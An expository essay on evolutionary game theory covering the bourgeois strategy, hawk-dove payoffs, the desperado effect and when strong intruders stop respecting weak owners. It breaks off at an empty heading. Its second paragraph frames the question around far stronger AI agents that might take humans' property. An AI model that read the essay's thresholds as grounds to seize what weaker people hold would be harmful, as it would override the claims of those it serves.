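# The bourgeois strategy and whether respect for ownership extends to owners who cannot fight back

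## What is the bourgeois strategy, and why can it be stable?

Animals of the same species often compete for something only one of them can have, such as a territory, a nest or a mate. Many of these disputes end without a fight because the latecomer leaves when the animal already in place challenges it. In the 1970s the British biologist John Maynard Smith explained this restraint with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. He argued that a population can settle its disputes by the rule "defend what you own, give way to other owners", and that natural selection can maintain this rule without a third party to enforce it. Biologists call this rule the bourgeois strategy.

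The argument concerns evenly matched contestants, where an intruder gives way because the owner would fight and the intruder might lose. It is much less clear how much the rule protects a weak owner, meaning one who would probably or certainly lose that fight. The question arises whenever a small animal holds a burrow that a large one wants, and writers on artificial intelligence now raise it about humans whose property far stronger AI agents might take. The answer depends on why the rule is stable between equals, so this section covers that case first.

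### Why animals fight with restraint

Male snakes of many species wrestle each other without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together but hold off when an opponent turns away and exposes its side. This restraint is puzzling because winners tend to leave more offspring, so we would expect natural selection to produce the deadliest possible fighters. Biologists of the time usually explained it by saying that deadly fighting would endanger the species. That explanation depends on group selection, the spread of traits because they benefit a whole group, which works only in rather special circumstances.

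The mathematician Karl Sigmund (2005), in *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory*, traces the alternative to George Price, an American outsider who in 1970 sent *Nature* a manuscript on retaliation in animal fights. Maynard Smith saw its merits but could not recommend it because it was far too long for the journal. He then spent three months in Chicago working out the mathematics. While writing it up, he found that Price had never published the idea, and contacted him. In their joint paper, *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked which way of fighting would spread if selection acted only on individuals.

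In this literature, a strategy specifies what an individual will do in every situation it may meet. It requires no thought, since genes can supply it. The payoff of a contest is the change it makes to the number of offspring an individual can expect, so food, time, wounds and matings can be measured on a single scale. Fighting ability, also called resource-holding potential or power (RHP), is a contestant's capacity to win an escalated fight. An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is one that no rare alternative can outperform once nearly everyone follows it.

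The ESS has an exact definition, which Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, explained at more length. Write E(J, I) for the payoff to an individual playing J against an opponent playing I. Then I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, one of these holds:

- E(I, I) > E(J, I), or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

While J is rare, almost every opponent plays I, so each strategy's success depends on how well it does against I. The rare meetings with J decide which strategy does better only if both do equally well against I.

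Maynard Smith and Price tested five strategies on a computer, with 2,000 simulated contests for each pairing. They gave every contestant the same fighting ability, scored a win at 60 and a serious injury at −100, and added smaller sums for scratches and for time saved. "Hawks", who always used dangerous tactics, averaged −19.5 against each other. A "Mouse", who never used them and ran from anyone who did, averaged 19.5 against Hawks, so Mice could invade a population of Hawks. Hawks could also invade a population of Mice, where a Hawk averaged 80 and a Mouse 29. No other strategy could beat "Retaliator", who used harmless tactics until the opponent turned dangerous and then replied in kind. The contests did not involve ownership, but they showed that the threat of being hurt in return can restrain a selfish fighter, and the later argument about ownership relies on the same threat.

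### The hawk-dove game

Most people now learn a simpler version from Maynard Smith and Parker's *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (1976), which cuts the choices to two. A Hawk escalates until it is injured or its opponent retreats. A Dove (the Mouse, renamed) displays, and retreats if its opponent escalates. Getting the resource adds V to a contestant's payoff, and losing a fight subtracts C. The table shows the payoff to the contestant named on the left when V is 10 and C is 20.

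| | against Hawk | against Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 = −5 | V = 10 |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 = 5 |

When two Hawks meet, they fight, and each has an even chance of winning 10 or losing 20, for an average of −5. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk takes the 10 and the Dove leaves unhurt with nothing. When two Doves meet, they display at each other until one gives up, and each wins half the time, for an average of 5.

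Neither pure strategy is stable here, because a lone Hawk among Doves gets 10 while the Doves get 5, and a lone Dove among Hawks gets 0 while the Hawks get −5. The population therefore settles at a mixture in which Hawk and Dove do equally well. If a fraction p of opponents play Hawk, a Hawk averages −5p + 10(1 − p) and a Dove averages 5(1 − p). These are equal when p is 1/2, or in general when p = V/C. The mixture can consist of some individuals who always play Hawk and others who always play Dove, or of individuals who each play Hawk half the time.

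Everyone in this population averages only 2.5. Two Hawks meet in one contest out of four, and the one that is beaten loses 20, so fights reduce the total payoff by an average of 5 per contest, half the value of the resource. Peaceful sharing would give each contestant 5, but a single Hawk could invade a population of Doves.

### Adding an owner

In the 1974 paper, Maynard Smith remarked that rational beings in such a position would toss a coin and let the loser leave at once. He then asked whether animals could reach an equally good solution without reason or group selection. He proposed that a visible difference between the contestants, such as who arrived first, could settle the contest in place of a coin toss.

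He worked this out for contests of endurance, in which both sides lose something for every minute they wait and the one prepared to wait longer wins. If nothing distinguishes the two sides, the stable outcome is a random spread of waiting times, and contestants lose as much by waiting as they win, on average. Suppose instead that one contestant is labelled "early" and the other "late", that both can see the labels, and that every individual holds each label equally often. If everyone follows the rule "wait a very long time if early, leave at once if late", each gains V/2 on average, where V is the value of the prize, and no strategy that ignores the label can beat the rule.

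Maynard Smith and Parker found the same result in the hawk-dove game, but they described the winning rule only as "escalate if A, retreat if B". Maynard Smith (1982) calls it Bourgeois in *Asymmetric games*, a chapter of *Evolution and the Theory of Games*. A Bourgeois player plays Hawk when it is the owner and Dove when it is the intruder. Lecture slides from the University of Maryland give the full set of payoffs, which are as follows when V = 10 and C = 20.

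| | against Hawk | against Dove | against Bourgeois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 = −5 | V = 10 | 3V/4 − C/4 = 2.5 |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 = 5 | V/4 = 2.5 |
| Bourgeois | (V − C)/4 = −2.5 | 3V/4 = 7.5 | V/2 = 5 |

The last column determines whether Bourgeois is stable, because in a population of Bourgeois players nearly every opponent plays Bourgeois. All three entries in that column depend on each contestant being the owner in half its contests.

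When two Bourgeois players meet, the owner escalates and the intruder retreats, so the owner gets 10 and the intruder gets 0. A player's average across the two roles is 5.

A Hawk mutant does as well as a Bourgeois when it is the owner, because it escalates, the Bourgeois intruder retreats, and the mutant collects 10. When it is the intruder, both it and the owner escalate, and the fight is worth −5 to it. Its average payoff across the two roles is 2.5.

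A Dove mutant never fights. As owner, it meets an intruder who also only displays, so it keeps the resource half the time, for an average payoff of 5. As intruder, it retreats from an owner who escalates and gets 0. Its overall average is 2.5, the same as the Hawk's, but it loses out by failing to defend what it has rather than by attacking owners.

So the mutants earn half as much as everyone around them. Checking each role separately also covers every other rule an individual might follow, including random ones. Against an intruder who will retreat, an owner gets 10 by playing Hawk and 5 by playing Dove. Against an owner who will fight, an intruder gets −5 by playing Hawk and 0 by playing Dove. Bourgeois picks the better option in both roles, so no mixture of the two can improve on it.

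The owner's half of this holds for any positive V. The intruder's half holds only if fighting loses on average, which means (V − C)/2 must be negative and V must be less than C. If V rises to 30 and C stays at 20, a Hawk among Bourgeois players averages 17.5 against their 15, so Hawk spreads and respect for ownership disappears. If V equals C, the intruder neither gains nor loses on average by fighting. *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (2011), a set of lecture notes from the University of Helsinki, points out that the game then has no ESS. The condition does not depend on these particular numbers. A teaching page from the College of the Holy Cross uses a resource worth 50 and adds a penalty for time spent on display, and Bourgeois again does best, with 25 against 12.5 for Hawk and 7.5 for Dove.

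Bourgeois can also replace the old half-Hawk, half-Dove mixture. A rare Bourgeois player in that population averages 2.5, the same as everyone else, so the tie-breaking clause of the ESS definition applies. Bourgeois players average 5 against each other, while an individual playing the mixture averages only 2.5 against Bourgeois. The mixture is therefore no longer stable once contestants can tell owner from intruder. In the population that replaces it, Bourgeois players average 5, as Doves would by sharing, but a rare Hawk gets only 2.5, compared with 10 among Doves.

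Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006) stress in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior* that the reverse rule, anti-bourgeois, under which owners give way to intruders, is stable under exactly the same condition. The arithmetic therefore does not favour owners.

### A difference that changes nothing else

Real owners often have an advantage. An animal that has built a nest loses more by leaving it than a newcomer gains by taking it, and an insect already gripping its mate may be in a better position to fight. Maynard Smith and Parker treated these as asymmetries in payoff and in fighting ability, and distinguished both from what they called an uncorrelated asymmetry. This is a difference between contestants, such as who came first, that affects neither the value of the resource nor the chance of winning. The derivation of Bourgeois assumes that ownership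 is an uncorrelated asymmetry.

Maynard Smith and Parker doubted that any real contest is a pure case, where the difference between owner and intruder affects neither the stakes nor the odds. "No example can be given", they wrote, since almost any real difference between two animals will have some effect on one or the other. They studied the pure case anyway because they expected a dispute over the size of these effects. A critic might say that owners win because they have slightly more to lose, a defender of convention might answer that the difference is too slight to explain anything, and years of measurement might not settle the matter. If a convention can settle a contest even when this difference is zero, then whether conventions can work doesn't depend on its exact size. They didn't deny that owners often value a resource more or fight better for it, but claimed only that respect for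 ownership can exist where neither is true.

Two experiments persuaded Maynard Smith and Parker that something close to the bourgeois strategy occurs in nature. Hans Kummer put a male and a female hamadryas baboon, strangers to each other, in an enclosure for 15 minutes while a second male watched. When Kummer let the second male in, he avoided conflict and left the female with the first. Kummer later swapped the two males' roles, using another female, and again the first arrival kept her. A difference in strength cannot explain both outcomes, since the stronger male must have given way in one of them. A difference in how much the female was worth to each male is harder to rule out, and Maynard Smith and Parker conceded that a male who has spent effort winning a female over may have slightly more at stake.

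The other case, which they took from an unpublished account by a colleague named Gilbert, concerns the swallowtail butterfly *Papilio zelicaon* in California. Males occupy hilltops, where females come to mate, and a strange male normally retreats when the occupant challenges it. Gilbert let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days, keeping each in darkness on the days between. After two weeks he released both on the same day, and they had a long, damaging fight. Each had been the occupant, so neither had the cue that normally makes one male retreat. The model in Maynard Smith's 1982 chapter assumes that both contestants know for certain which role they have.

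Maynard Smith (1989), in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, wrote that this was the result that had interested him and Parker most, and he still compared it to animals tossing a coin. By then more than 330 publications had cited the 1976 paper. He suspected that one reason was that field workers wanted to prove it wrong, and had worked hard to show that owners value the resource more than intruders do. He said this was sometimes true but usually irrelevant, because ownership would settle the contest anyway. That claim goes a little beyond the mathematics. In the model, respect for ownership doesn't require a difference in value, but such differences could still contribute to it in any given species. Kokko and colleagues reported that by 2006 the prevailing opinion, which they did not share, had turned against pure convention as an explanation of territorial behaviour, because a close look usually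 finds some consistent difference between owners and intruders.

### Possession and ownership

Biologists use the word "owner" loosely. The College of the Holy Cross page defines ownership as possession, and *Privatization and property in biology* counts territories, nests, food caches and guarded mates as property. The question about weak owners requires distinguishing possession, which is holding a thing, from ownership, which is possession that others respect.

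The game shows the difference between possession and ownership. In the mixed population of Hawks and Doves, the first animal to reach a territory has only possession, and a newcomer displaces it in half of all contests. In a Bourgeois population, the first arrival keeps the territory every time because the other animals behave differently, even if that first animal is no stronger and no more attached to the place. The "owner" in the rule is whoever has possession when the contest begins, and ownership is what results when everyone follows the rule. A weak animal can possess a territory as long as no other animal comes to take it, but whether it can own the territory depends on what stronger animals do when they arrive.

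### What the derivation takes for granted

One assumption is that either side may win a fight. An intruder stays out because its expected payoff from fighting is −5, the average of a win worth 10 and a loss worth −20, each equally likely. So far, x, the probability that the intruder wins, has been 1/2.

Ownership is "uncorrelated" in the sense that being the owner does not shift the odds of a fight, but the odds still matter. Under the convention the intruder leaves, and the risk of injury makes leaving its better choice. When Maynard Smith extended his argument from contests of endurance to real fights in 1974, he said the logic carries over provided that both participants risk injury. An intruder who is certain to win runs no such risk, so an attack is worth 10 to it and retreat is worth 0, whoever was there first.

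The other assumption is role exchange, meaning that the same individual is sometimes the owner and sometimes the intruder. The figure of 5 for Bourgeois is an average over both roles. Maynard Smith and Parker built in role exchange by assuming that the genes that set an animal's strategy do not affect which role it gets. They recognised that if animals instead settled contests by a lasting feature such as skin colour, some would usually have the favoured role and others usually would not.

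An individual that is always the intruder gets 0 from every contest in a Bourgeois population, less than the 2.5 it would average in the mixed population, where nobody respects ownership. It still does better to retreat than to attack, because an attack on an equally strong owner is worth −5. But the rule never protects it, because it never owns anything, so its only reason to retreat is that the owner can hurt it.

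## Why should owners win rather than intruders, and when does respect break down?

The risk of injury explains why one of two equal contestants gives way, but not why the intruder should be the one to do so. Under the reverse rule, called anti-bourgeois, the intruder moves in and the owner leaves. Kokko and colleagues extend the payoff table to include this rule. With V = 10 and C = 20, the table's last two columns are as follows.

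| | against Bourgeois | against anti-bourgeois |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Dove | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Bourgeois | V/2 = 5 | V/2 − C/4 = 0 |
| Anti-bourgeois | V/2 − C/4 = 0 | V/2 = 5 |

In an anti-bourgeois population, an owner who fights meets an intruder who also fights, which is worth −5, so the owner does better to leave and take 0. An intruder facing an owner who will leave gets 10 by escalating and only 5 by displaying. As with Bourgeois, these are the better choices whenever V is less than C. A lone Bourgeois player does worst of all. It gets −5 as owner, because both sides fight, and 5 as intruder, because both sides display, so it averages 0 while the others average 5.

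Bourgeois players fight as owners and give way as intruders. In a population containing only them and players who do the reverse, whichever type is more common does better. Adding Hawks or Doves gives neither type an advantage in this simple game, because both average −2.5 against a Hawk and 7.5 against a Dove. Ownership isn't special as a cue, either, and Kokko and colleagues point out that "whoever faces the sun gives way" would settle contests equally well.

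Maynard Smith and Parker called the owner's victory the "commonsense" outcome and the intruder's victory the "paradoxical" one, but the expectation behind those labels does not follow from the mathematics. *Possession is nine tenths of the law* (2021) applies this point to human property, arguing that if any visible difference can produce an equally efficient convention, efficient coordination is a weaker argument for property in particular.

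Biologists have found that first arrivals have an advantage in animals from sea urchins to mammals, whereas Kokko and colleagues knew of only two species in which residents systematically retreat from intruders: a social spider and, in captivity, a fish called the goldeye. Since the basic model favours neither side, something outside it must favour owners.

### Attempts to rule out the reverse rule

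Maynard Smith suggested that owners win because the opposite rule, anti-bourgeois, leads to infinite regress. If every owner gives way to every newcomer, each displaced animal becomes an intruder, displaces another, and soon has to move again, so none stays in one place long enough to breed. *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games* retells his example of the social spider, in which an evicted spider enters a neighbour's web and the neighbour runs to the next, so one disturbance can set off a series of moves. The paper treats the disadvantage of relocating as sufficient to explain why anti-bourgeois is rare.

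For a long time this argument was only verbal. Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt (2014), in *Bourgeois versus anti-Bourgeois*, tested it with a model in which two contestants have a fixed probability of meeting again and incur a penalty for both taking and giving up ownership. When that probability is high enough relative to the penalties, Bourgeois can become the only stable convention. But anti-Bourgeois can still persist despite its wasteful swapping. When fighting does little harm, repeated meetings can even make anti-Bourgeois stable in a population where only Hawk would otherwise be stable. This is plausibly because an owner that leaves returns as an intruder at the next meeting and gets the resource back, so it has less reason to fight.

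Another possibility is that animals sometimes mistake their roles. An owner leaves to feed, a second animal settles in, and when the owner returns, both may behave as owners. The swallowtail butterflies that fought over a hilltop were in this position. Mesterton-Gibbons, Karabiyik and Sherratt (2014), in *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited*, found that Bourgeois is stable under a wider range of conditions if intruders sometimes believe they are owners. When animals meet repeatedly, these mistakes help Bourgeois evolve in cases that previously required owners to be better fighters.

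Although confusion about ownership causes fights under Bourgeois, it also helps the strategy by weakening the alternative, anti-bourgeois. In an anti-bourgeois population, an intruder that thinks it is the owner displays instead of attacking, so an owner that stands firm will sometimes keep its territory unhurt. Mesterton-Gibbons and colleagues nevertheless conclude that mistakes do not fully explain why anti-bourgeois is so rare.

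Several earlier models produced respect for ownership, but Kokko and colleagues object that each had built in an advantage for owners. One fixed the owner's chance of winning at one half or more, and another let the outcomes of fights follow true fighting ability. Such models show that a convention can reinforce an existing advantage, but not whether owners would come to win without one.

### When behaviour changes the stakes

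Kokko and colleagues built a model in which owners begin with no advantage in fighting. They object to treating V and C as fixed, because how animals behave affects how many die, how many territories fall vacant and how long owners keep theirs. For example, a territory is worth less if rivals challenge its owner every day.

In their model, owners breed on their territories, and the remaining animals, called floaters, do not breed. Every newborn starts as a floater and can acquire a territory by finding one whose owner has died or by displacing a living owner. When an owner and a floater meet, each chooses whether to fight, and the loser may die. The model takes four quantities as given: the death rates of owners and of floaters from other causes, the chance that losing a fight is fatal, and the number of occupied territories a floater inspects in a given time. The number of floaters and the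 supply of vacancies then depend on how the animals behave.

The population can settle into one of these stable states:

- no respect, in which owners and floaters always fight;
- complete respect, in which owners always defend and floaters never challenge;
- partial respect, in which owners always defend and floaters sometimes challenge;
- the paradoxical state, in which owners leave and floaters take over.

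Peaceful sharing is never stable. Complete respect for ownership requires a rapid turnover of owners, because floaters will all wait for a vacancy only if vacancies come up quickly. If d is the chance that the loser of a fight dies, and an owner produces one offspring per unit of time, then owners must die of other causes at a rate above 1/(1 + d). This threshold is two-thirds of the owners' birth rate when half the losers die, and still half of it when every loser dies.

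This feedback affects the two roles differently. Aggression by floaters limits itself, because more of them die in fights, fewer compete for vacancies, and a floater that simply waits does better than before. If owners become more aggressive, fights also reduce the number of floaters, but this makes a territory more secure and so more worth defending, which encourages further defence. Eshel and Sansone argued in 1995 that fights keep owners and intruders changing places, so the roles remain arbitrary and the paradoxical rule can prevail. Kokko and colleagues reply that this holds only while the payoffs stay constant.

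Even with the feedback, any conditions that make complete or partial respect stable also make the paradoxical state stable, so where a population ends up depends on where it began. Kokko and colleagues started with a population in which everyone fights, because respect has to evolve from something. They drew 1,000 random sets of values for the four given quantities and followed how behaviour evolved under each set.

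The population stayed at no respect in 398 cases, moved to complete or partial respect in 592, and reached the paradoxical state in only 10. Those 10 cases had a strange pattern of deaths, in which floaters hardly ever died and the owners' death rate from causes other than fighting was on average 44 times that of floaters.

These counts come from randomly chosen numbers, so they do not estimate how many real species respect ownership. They do show that a population of fighters will rarely arrive at the anti-bourgeois strategy, and that respect often fails to develop even between equals, since two populations in five never developed it.

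Argasinski and Rudnicki (2019), in *Replicator dynamics for the game theoretic selection models based on state*, a manuscript they describe as work in progress, tracked how animals move between the two roles. In their simulations, too, both conventions can be stable, and when only those two types are present, whichever starts with more than half the population again takes over. If some Hawks or Doves are also present, though, Bourgeois can take over from a smaller initial share, unlike in the simple game. For some parameter values, Bourgeois is not stable by itself but persists alongside a small fraction of Hawks, so owners occasionally face a challenger, much as they do under partial respect.

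### When ownership is a sign of strength

In the models so far, all the animals fight equally well. Kokko and colleagues also considered a population in which half the newborns are strong and half weak, and a strong animal always beats a weak one. Strength is not inherited. The animals know whether they are owners or floaters, but they do not know how strong they or their opponents are.

Strong animals accumulate on territories because they win fights. In one worked example, 94% of owners are strong, compared with 48% of floaters. A random floater then has only about a 27% chance of beating a random owner, so floaters challenge owners in about 23% of encounters. If all animals fought equally well, these figures would be 50% and about 40%.

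Kokko and colleagues regard this effect as fairly slight, because partial respect already existed before they added differences in strength. In another case, where 35% of losers die, adding these differences produces partial respect where there was none, but intruders still challenge owners 78% of the time. In this model, differences in strength mainly reinforce respect that already exists.

A weak owner's protection depends on the assumption that nobody can see its strength. A strong floater has a 53% chance of beating an owner picked at random, since nearly all owners are as strong as it is, but it is certain to beat an owner it knows to be weak. The weak 6% of owners therefore benefit from being indistinguishable from the strong majority. When ownership protects by signalling strength, it does not protect owners whom everyone knows to be weak.

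### The desperado effect

Under Bourgeois, even an animal that is always the intruder retreats from an equally strong owner if C stays at 20. Grafen (1987), in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*, pointed out that C cannot stay fixed when the population's customs change. Properly measured, C is how many fewer offspring an animal can expect if it fights and loses than if it retreats. An animal that will probably never breed has very few expected offspring to lose.

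Suppose an owner can expect 10 more offspring and the loser of a fight dies. If vacancies are common, an intruder that retreats might still expect 6. It would gain 4 by winning and lose 6 by dying, so V is less than C and it should avoid fighting an equal. If vacancies are so rare that a retreating intruder can expect only 0.5, V becomes 9.5 and C becomes 0.5. Fighting an equal would then yield an average of 4.5 more offspring than retreating. Even an intruder with a 10% chance of winning should attack, because it would still average 0.5 more offspring than if it retreated.

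Respect for ownership itself pushes V and C in this direction. Where everyone respects owners, an animal that wins a territory will probably keep it for a long time, which raises V. An animal without a territory is unlikely to get one later, so it has less to lose by fighting, which lowers C. Where nobody respects owners, V is lower because a holder may soon lose its territory, and C is higher because a loser may win one later. The condition V < C is therefore hardest to meet in a population that respects ownership. If a retreating intruder has no chance of breeding, C is zero, and Bourgeois cannot be stable for any positive V.

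Grafen gives three conditions for this breakdown, which biologists call the desperado effect:

- territories last for some time;
- an animal needs a territory in order to reproduce;
- vacant territories are rare.

Small departures from these conditions change the argument only slightly. Under these conditions, respect can also break down when owners are somewhat better fighters, because an animal with no other prospect of breeding will fight at poor odds. Such owners cannot keep intruders away just by displaying strength and will have to fight for what they hold. Grafen's example of a species in which Bourgeois may still be stable is the speckled wood butterfly, whose territories are short-lived patches of sunlight.

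### Rules that create permanent losers

Ownership is only one asymmetry that can decide who wins a contest. Grafen calls an asymmetry divisive if respecting it creates a class of individuals who will always lose from some point in their lives onward. He illustrates this by contrasting size with age.

Adult size is divisive when it stays fixed for life, because under the rule "the larger animal wins" the smallest adult loses every contest. If only winners reproduce, that animal loses nothing by fighting, so the rule cannot be evolutionarily stable as long as the animal has some chance of winning a fight.

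Age works differently because an animal's role changes over its life. Under the rule "the older animal wins", a young animal loses to its elders now, but if it survives, younger animals will later give way to it. Fighting too early risks those future wins. The opposite rule, "the younger animal wins", is not stable, because an old animal can expect only further defeats and has no reason to avoid a dangerous fight.

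Grafen's example of age shows that roles need not change as often as in the basic Bourgeois model. One change in a lifetime can be enough, provided it lies ahead and is worth waiting for. An animal that has already had its turn is in the same position as one that will never get a turn. Queueing for vacant territories works in a similar way, because a floater has a future to protect only if it is likely to live long enough to become an owner.

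A young animal defers to an old owner only because it could die in a fight and lose its chance to be the favoured party later. If it could push the owner out without danger to itself, it would gain a territory now and keep all its later prospects, so those prospects would give it no reason to hold back.

### Respect for ownership and respect for owners

Owners may appear to win often even if intruders have good reason to fight for lasting territories. Grafen's explanation is that many of these victories are not contests over ownership. An animal looking for a vacant territory has to provoke any owner into showing itself and then leave when one appears. An animal that has decided to fight may first test several owners to find out which it can beat. An observer will therefore record many retreats by intruders and perhaps one serious fight, against the weakest owner the intruder could find.

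Grafen therefore separates respect for ownership from respect for owners. An intruder that respects ownership would leave any occupant alone because it is the occupant. An intruder that respects owners leaves them alone because they tend to be large and fight well, as expected if they won their territories by fighting. Intruders would usually retreat in both cases. But only respect for ownership would protect an occupant that had become weak, since an intruder choosing its opponent by strength would pick the weak one first.

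He accepts that Bourgeois can settle disputes whose outcome matters little to an animal's lifetime success, such as a male lion's access to one female among the many he may meet. But he expects serious fights, even at the risk of death, over territories that determine whether an animal will breed at all.

Kokko and colleagues reply that if life without a territory is hopeless, an owner has as much to lose by leaving as an intruder has to gain by getting in, so desperation alone does not explain why the two should behave differently. A floater's position is also not always hopeless. Waiting becomes a better option when owners often die or when floaters kill one another in fights, and a population can then settle at partial respect for ownership rather than none.

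Grafen asked why an intruder would approach an occupied territory if respect were complete and it always retreated. Partial respect also removes this puzzle, since intruders in the Kokko model approach because they sometimes fight.

A study of mouthbrooding cichlid fish left out every encounter in which the intruder retreated without a fight, and those made up 95% of the total. Counting only fights will therefore miss most cases of respect, if it exists. Counting every retreat may overstate respect, because some intruders may leave only because they were looking for a vacant territory. An intruder's willingness to fight is better evidence of respect than who wins, but it is much harder to measure.

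The reply limits Grafen's argument more than it refutes it. In the Kokko model, disregard for ownership is stable when floaters die young, owners live long and new territories are hard to find, which is when an intruder has least to gain by waiting. Complete respect holds only if owners die quickly, which also supports Grafen. The model extends the argument by showing that respect can weaken gradually, because each floater that dies fighting improves the prospects of those that wait.

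### The desperate intruder and the strong one

Grafen's desperado usually loses out under the existing order and may well be the weaker fighter. An intruder much stronger than the owner may also ignore ownership, but for a different reason. Let x again be the probability that the intruder wins. Fighting is then worth xV − (1 − x)C to the intruder and retreating is worth 0, so the intruder is deterred from fighting by (1 − x)C, the probability of defeat multiplied by the loss from defeat. This product is small for the desperado because it has little future to lose, which makes C small, and for the strong intruder because it will probably win, which makes 1 − x small.

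More vacancies can restrain a desperate intruder by giving it something to lose, and so can a rule that will favour it later in life. In the example above, raising a retreating intruder's prospects from 0.5 offspring to 6 turned an attack on an equal from a gain of 4.5 into a loss of 1. The same improvement would not restrain an intruder that was certain to win, because C, however large, drops out of the calculation when x is 1. The improvement lowers V from 9.5 to 4, since the intruder now needs the territory less, but attacking still yields 4 more offspring than retreating.

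## How weak can an owner be before respect stops paying?

Most weak owners have some chance of winning a fight, and a small chance may be enough to keep a stronger intruder out if a defeat would hurt it badly. Since attacking a defending owner is worth xV − (1 − x)C to the intruder and retreating is worth 0, the intruder does better to retreat only if (1 − x)C is larger than xV. Dividing both by (1 − x)V gives the condition

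C/V > x/(1 − x).

The right-hand side is the intruder's odds of winning. Between equals the odds are 1, and the condition becomes the familiar V < C. The required ratio of C to V rises steeply as the owner gets weaker.

| Intruder's chance of winning (x) | C/V must exceed | C must exceed, if V is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 990 |
| 1 | no finite value is enough | no finite value is enough |

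In the basic game, where V is 10 and C is 20, intruders respect ownership until their chance of winning a fight reaches two-thirds.

If Grafen is right that C measures lost offspring, C can be no larger than the number of offspring the intruder could have expected after retreating, which is what it loses if it dies. An intruder that risks death and has a 90% chance of winning (x = 0.9) will therefore respect the owner only if the territory would add less than a ninth to those expected offspring. At x = 0.99, the territory must add less than about 1%. In the earlier example with plentiful vacancies, an intruder could expect 6 offspring if it retreated and 4 more if it won. C/V is then 1.5, so the intruder should attack any owner it has more than a 60% chance of beating. Grafen expected conventions to settle only disputes of minor importance, and the weaker the owner is, the less the territory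 can add before the intruder should attack.

### When the stronger side gives way

Maynard Smith and Parker derived the same inequality for contests between a larger and a smaller animal, in which the larger one wins a fight with probability x, now above one half. If each animal knows which of the two it is, these rules can be stable:

- both escalate, if C/V is less than (1 − x)/x;
- the larger escalates and the smaller retreats, if C/V is greater than (1 − x)/x;
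- the smaller escalates and the larger retreats, if C/V is greater than x/(1 − x).

They called the rule that the larger animal retreats "paradoxical", the same word they used for intruders winning against owners. A strong intruder that respects a weak owner is in the same position as that larger animal. When x is 0.9, the rule that the larger animal wins is stable if C is more than a ninth of V, but the paradoxical rule is stable only if C is more than nine times V.

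Maynard Smith and Parker listed three conditions that favour the paradoxical rule: injury is severe relative to the prize, both animals know for certain which is larger, and size is a poor guide to who would win. The rule survives because a larger animal that breaks it runs a real risk of injury, which would disappear if size decided every fight.

They also examined what happens when animals misjudge each other's size. In their example, half the population is large and half small, and each animal judges its opponent's relative size correctly two times in three. If large animals always win, the paradoxical rule is not stable at any ratio of C to V. If they win two fights in three, it is stable when C is between a little over 2 and 18 times V. Above 18, the rule fails because two animals that each take the other to be larger will both escalate, and their injuries outweigh what they gain from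 the rule.

Even where the paradoxical rule could persist, a population is unlikely to arrive at it. If x is 0.9, V is 10 and C is 200, either side's victory can be a stable convention. Maynard Smith and Parker's formulas imply that the weaker side does better to retreat once the stronger side escalates in more than about 3% of contests, whereas the stronger side does better to retreat only if the weaker side escalates in more than 31%. A population that ignored size would escalate in 5% of contests (V/C). Since 5% lies between these thresholds, the population would move towards the convention in which the stronger side wins.

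In a population that already respects ownership, weak owners may defend and strong intruders may retreat out of a habit that evolved between equals. This habit can persist as long as C/V stays above the threshold. Maynard Smith and Parker's doubts about paradoxical rules therefore apply more strongly to how such a rule would begin than to whether an existing one would collapse.

In games of this kind, it is not stable for strong intruders to challenge weak owners only some of the time. The German economist Reinhard Selten proved in *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts* (1988) that if opponents always have different roles, such as owner and intruder, an ESS must be pure, meaning that it never randomises within a role. The result holds even if each contestant has incomplete information about the other's role.

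The Helsinki lecture notes by Geritz (2011) prove the same point by showing that an ESS for such roles must do strictly better against itself than any alternative does against it. For an intruder to randomise, attack and retreat would have to be equally good, since otherwise it would gain by dropping the worse one. But then a mutant that attacked slightly more often as an intruder would do as well as everyone else, and no worse against its own kind, because two intruders never meet. Nothing would hold the population at its original rate of attack. Partial respect is possible in the model of Kokko and colleagues because the payoffs there change as floaters die in fights, whereas here V and C are fixed.

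### Owners who cannot hurt an intruder

An owner can be good at defending its property and still fail to deter intruders. Suppose an owner repels nine intruders out of ten but never injures any of them, so that x is 0.1 and C is 0. With V at 10, each attempt gains the intruder 1 on average, and a failed attempt does it no harm. The threshold is not met, because 0 is not greater than 1/9. The intruder can also keep trying, and after seven attempts it has a better than even chance of having succeeded. Such an owner can deter intruders only if an attempt takes more time or effort than it is worth.

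The cost C can come from sources other than the owner's ability to fight. Punishment by others would raise it, as would losing whatever the owner would have gone on producing for the intruder. The inequality applies whatever the source, provided the intruder bears the cost when it attacks and loses. A cost that the intruder would bear even after winning protects the owner better, because it lowers the value of success and can deter at x = 1 as well.

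A strong intruder may also be able to find out whether an owner is weak with little harm to itself. Maynard Smith and Parker modelled a contest fought in rounds, like a butting match between two rams. Winning the prize added 10 to an animal's payoff, and losing rounds one to five subtracted 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 respectively. Neither animal knew beforehand which was stronger, though both knew how unequal such contests usually were. When the stronger animal had at least a 95% chance of winning each round, the stable rule was to leave after losing the first. Between equals, 28% of animals left after losing one round and 72% were prepared to go on to the fourth.

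An intruder with a 95% chance of winning each round would therefore expect about 9.45 from starting such a contest, provided the loser of the first round leaves. If every contest were a single all-out fight, C would have to exceed 190 to deter this intruder. A dangerous owner does not deter much if an intruder can test it by risking the loss of one round and withdraw before serious injuries begin.

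An owner can sometimes hide its weakness instead. An intruder acts on what it believes x to be, so an owner may be safer if it looks larger than it is. Maynard Smith and Parker found that such bluffing can spread through a population, especially if bluffers choose their fights by their true size. Selection then favours animals that can see through the bluff, but not always. An animal that recognises a larger-looking opponent as its equal will sometimes fight it, and in one version of their model this ability spreads only if C is less than twice V. A convincing bluff is therefore more likely to last where injuries are serious.

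### Would the owner carry out its threat?

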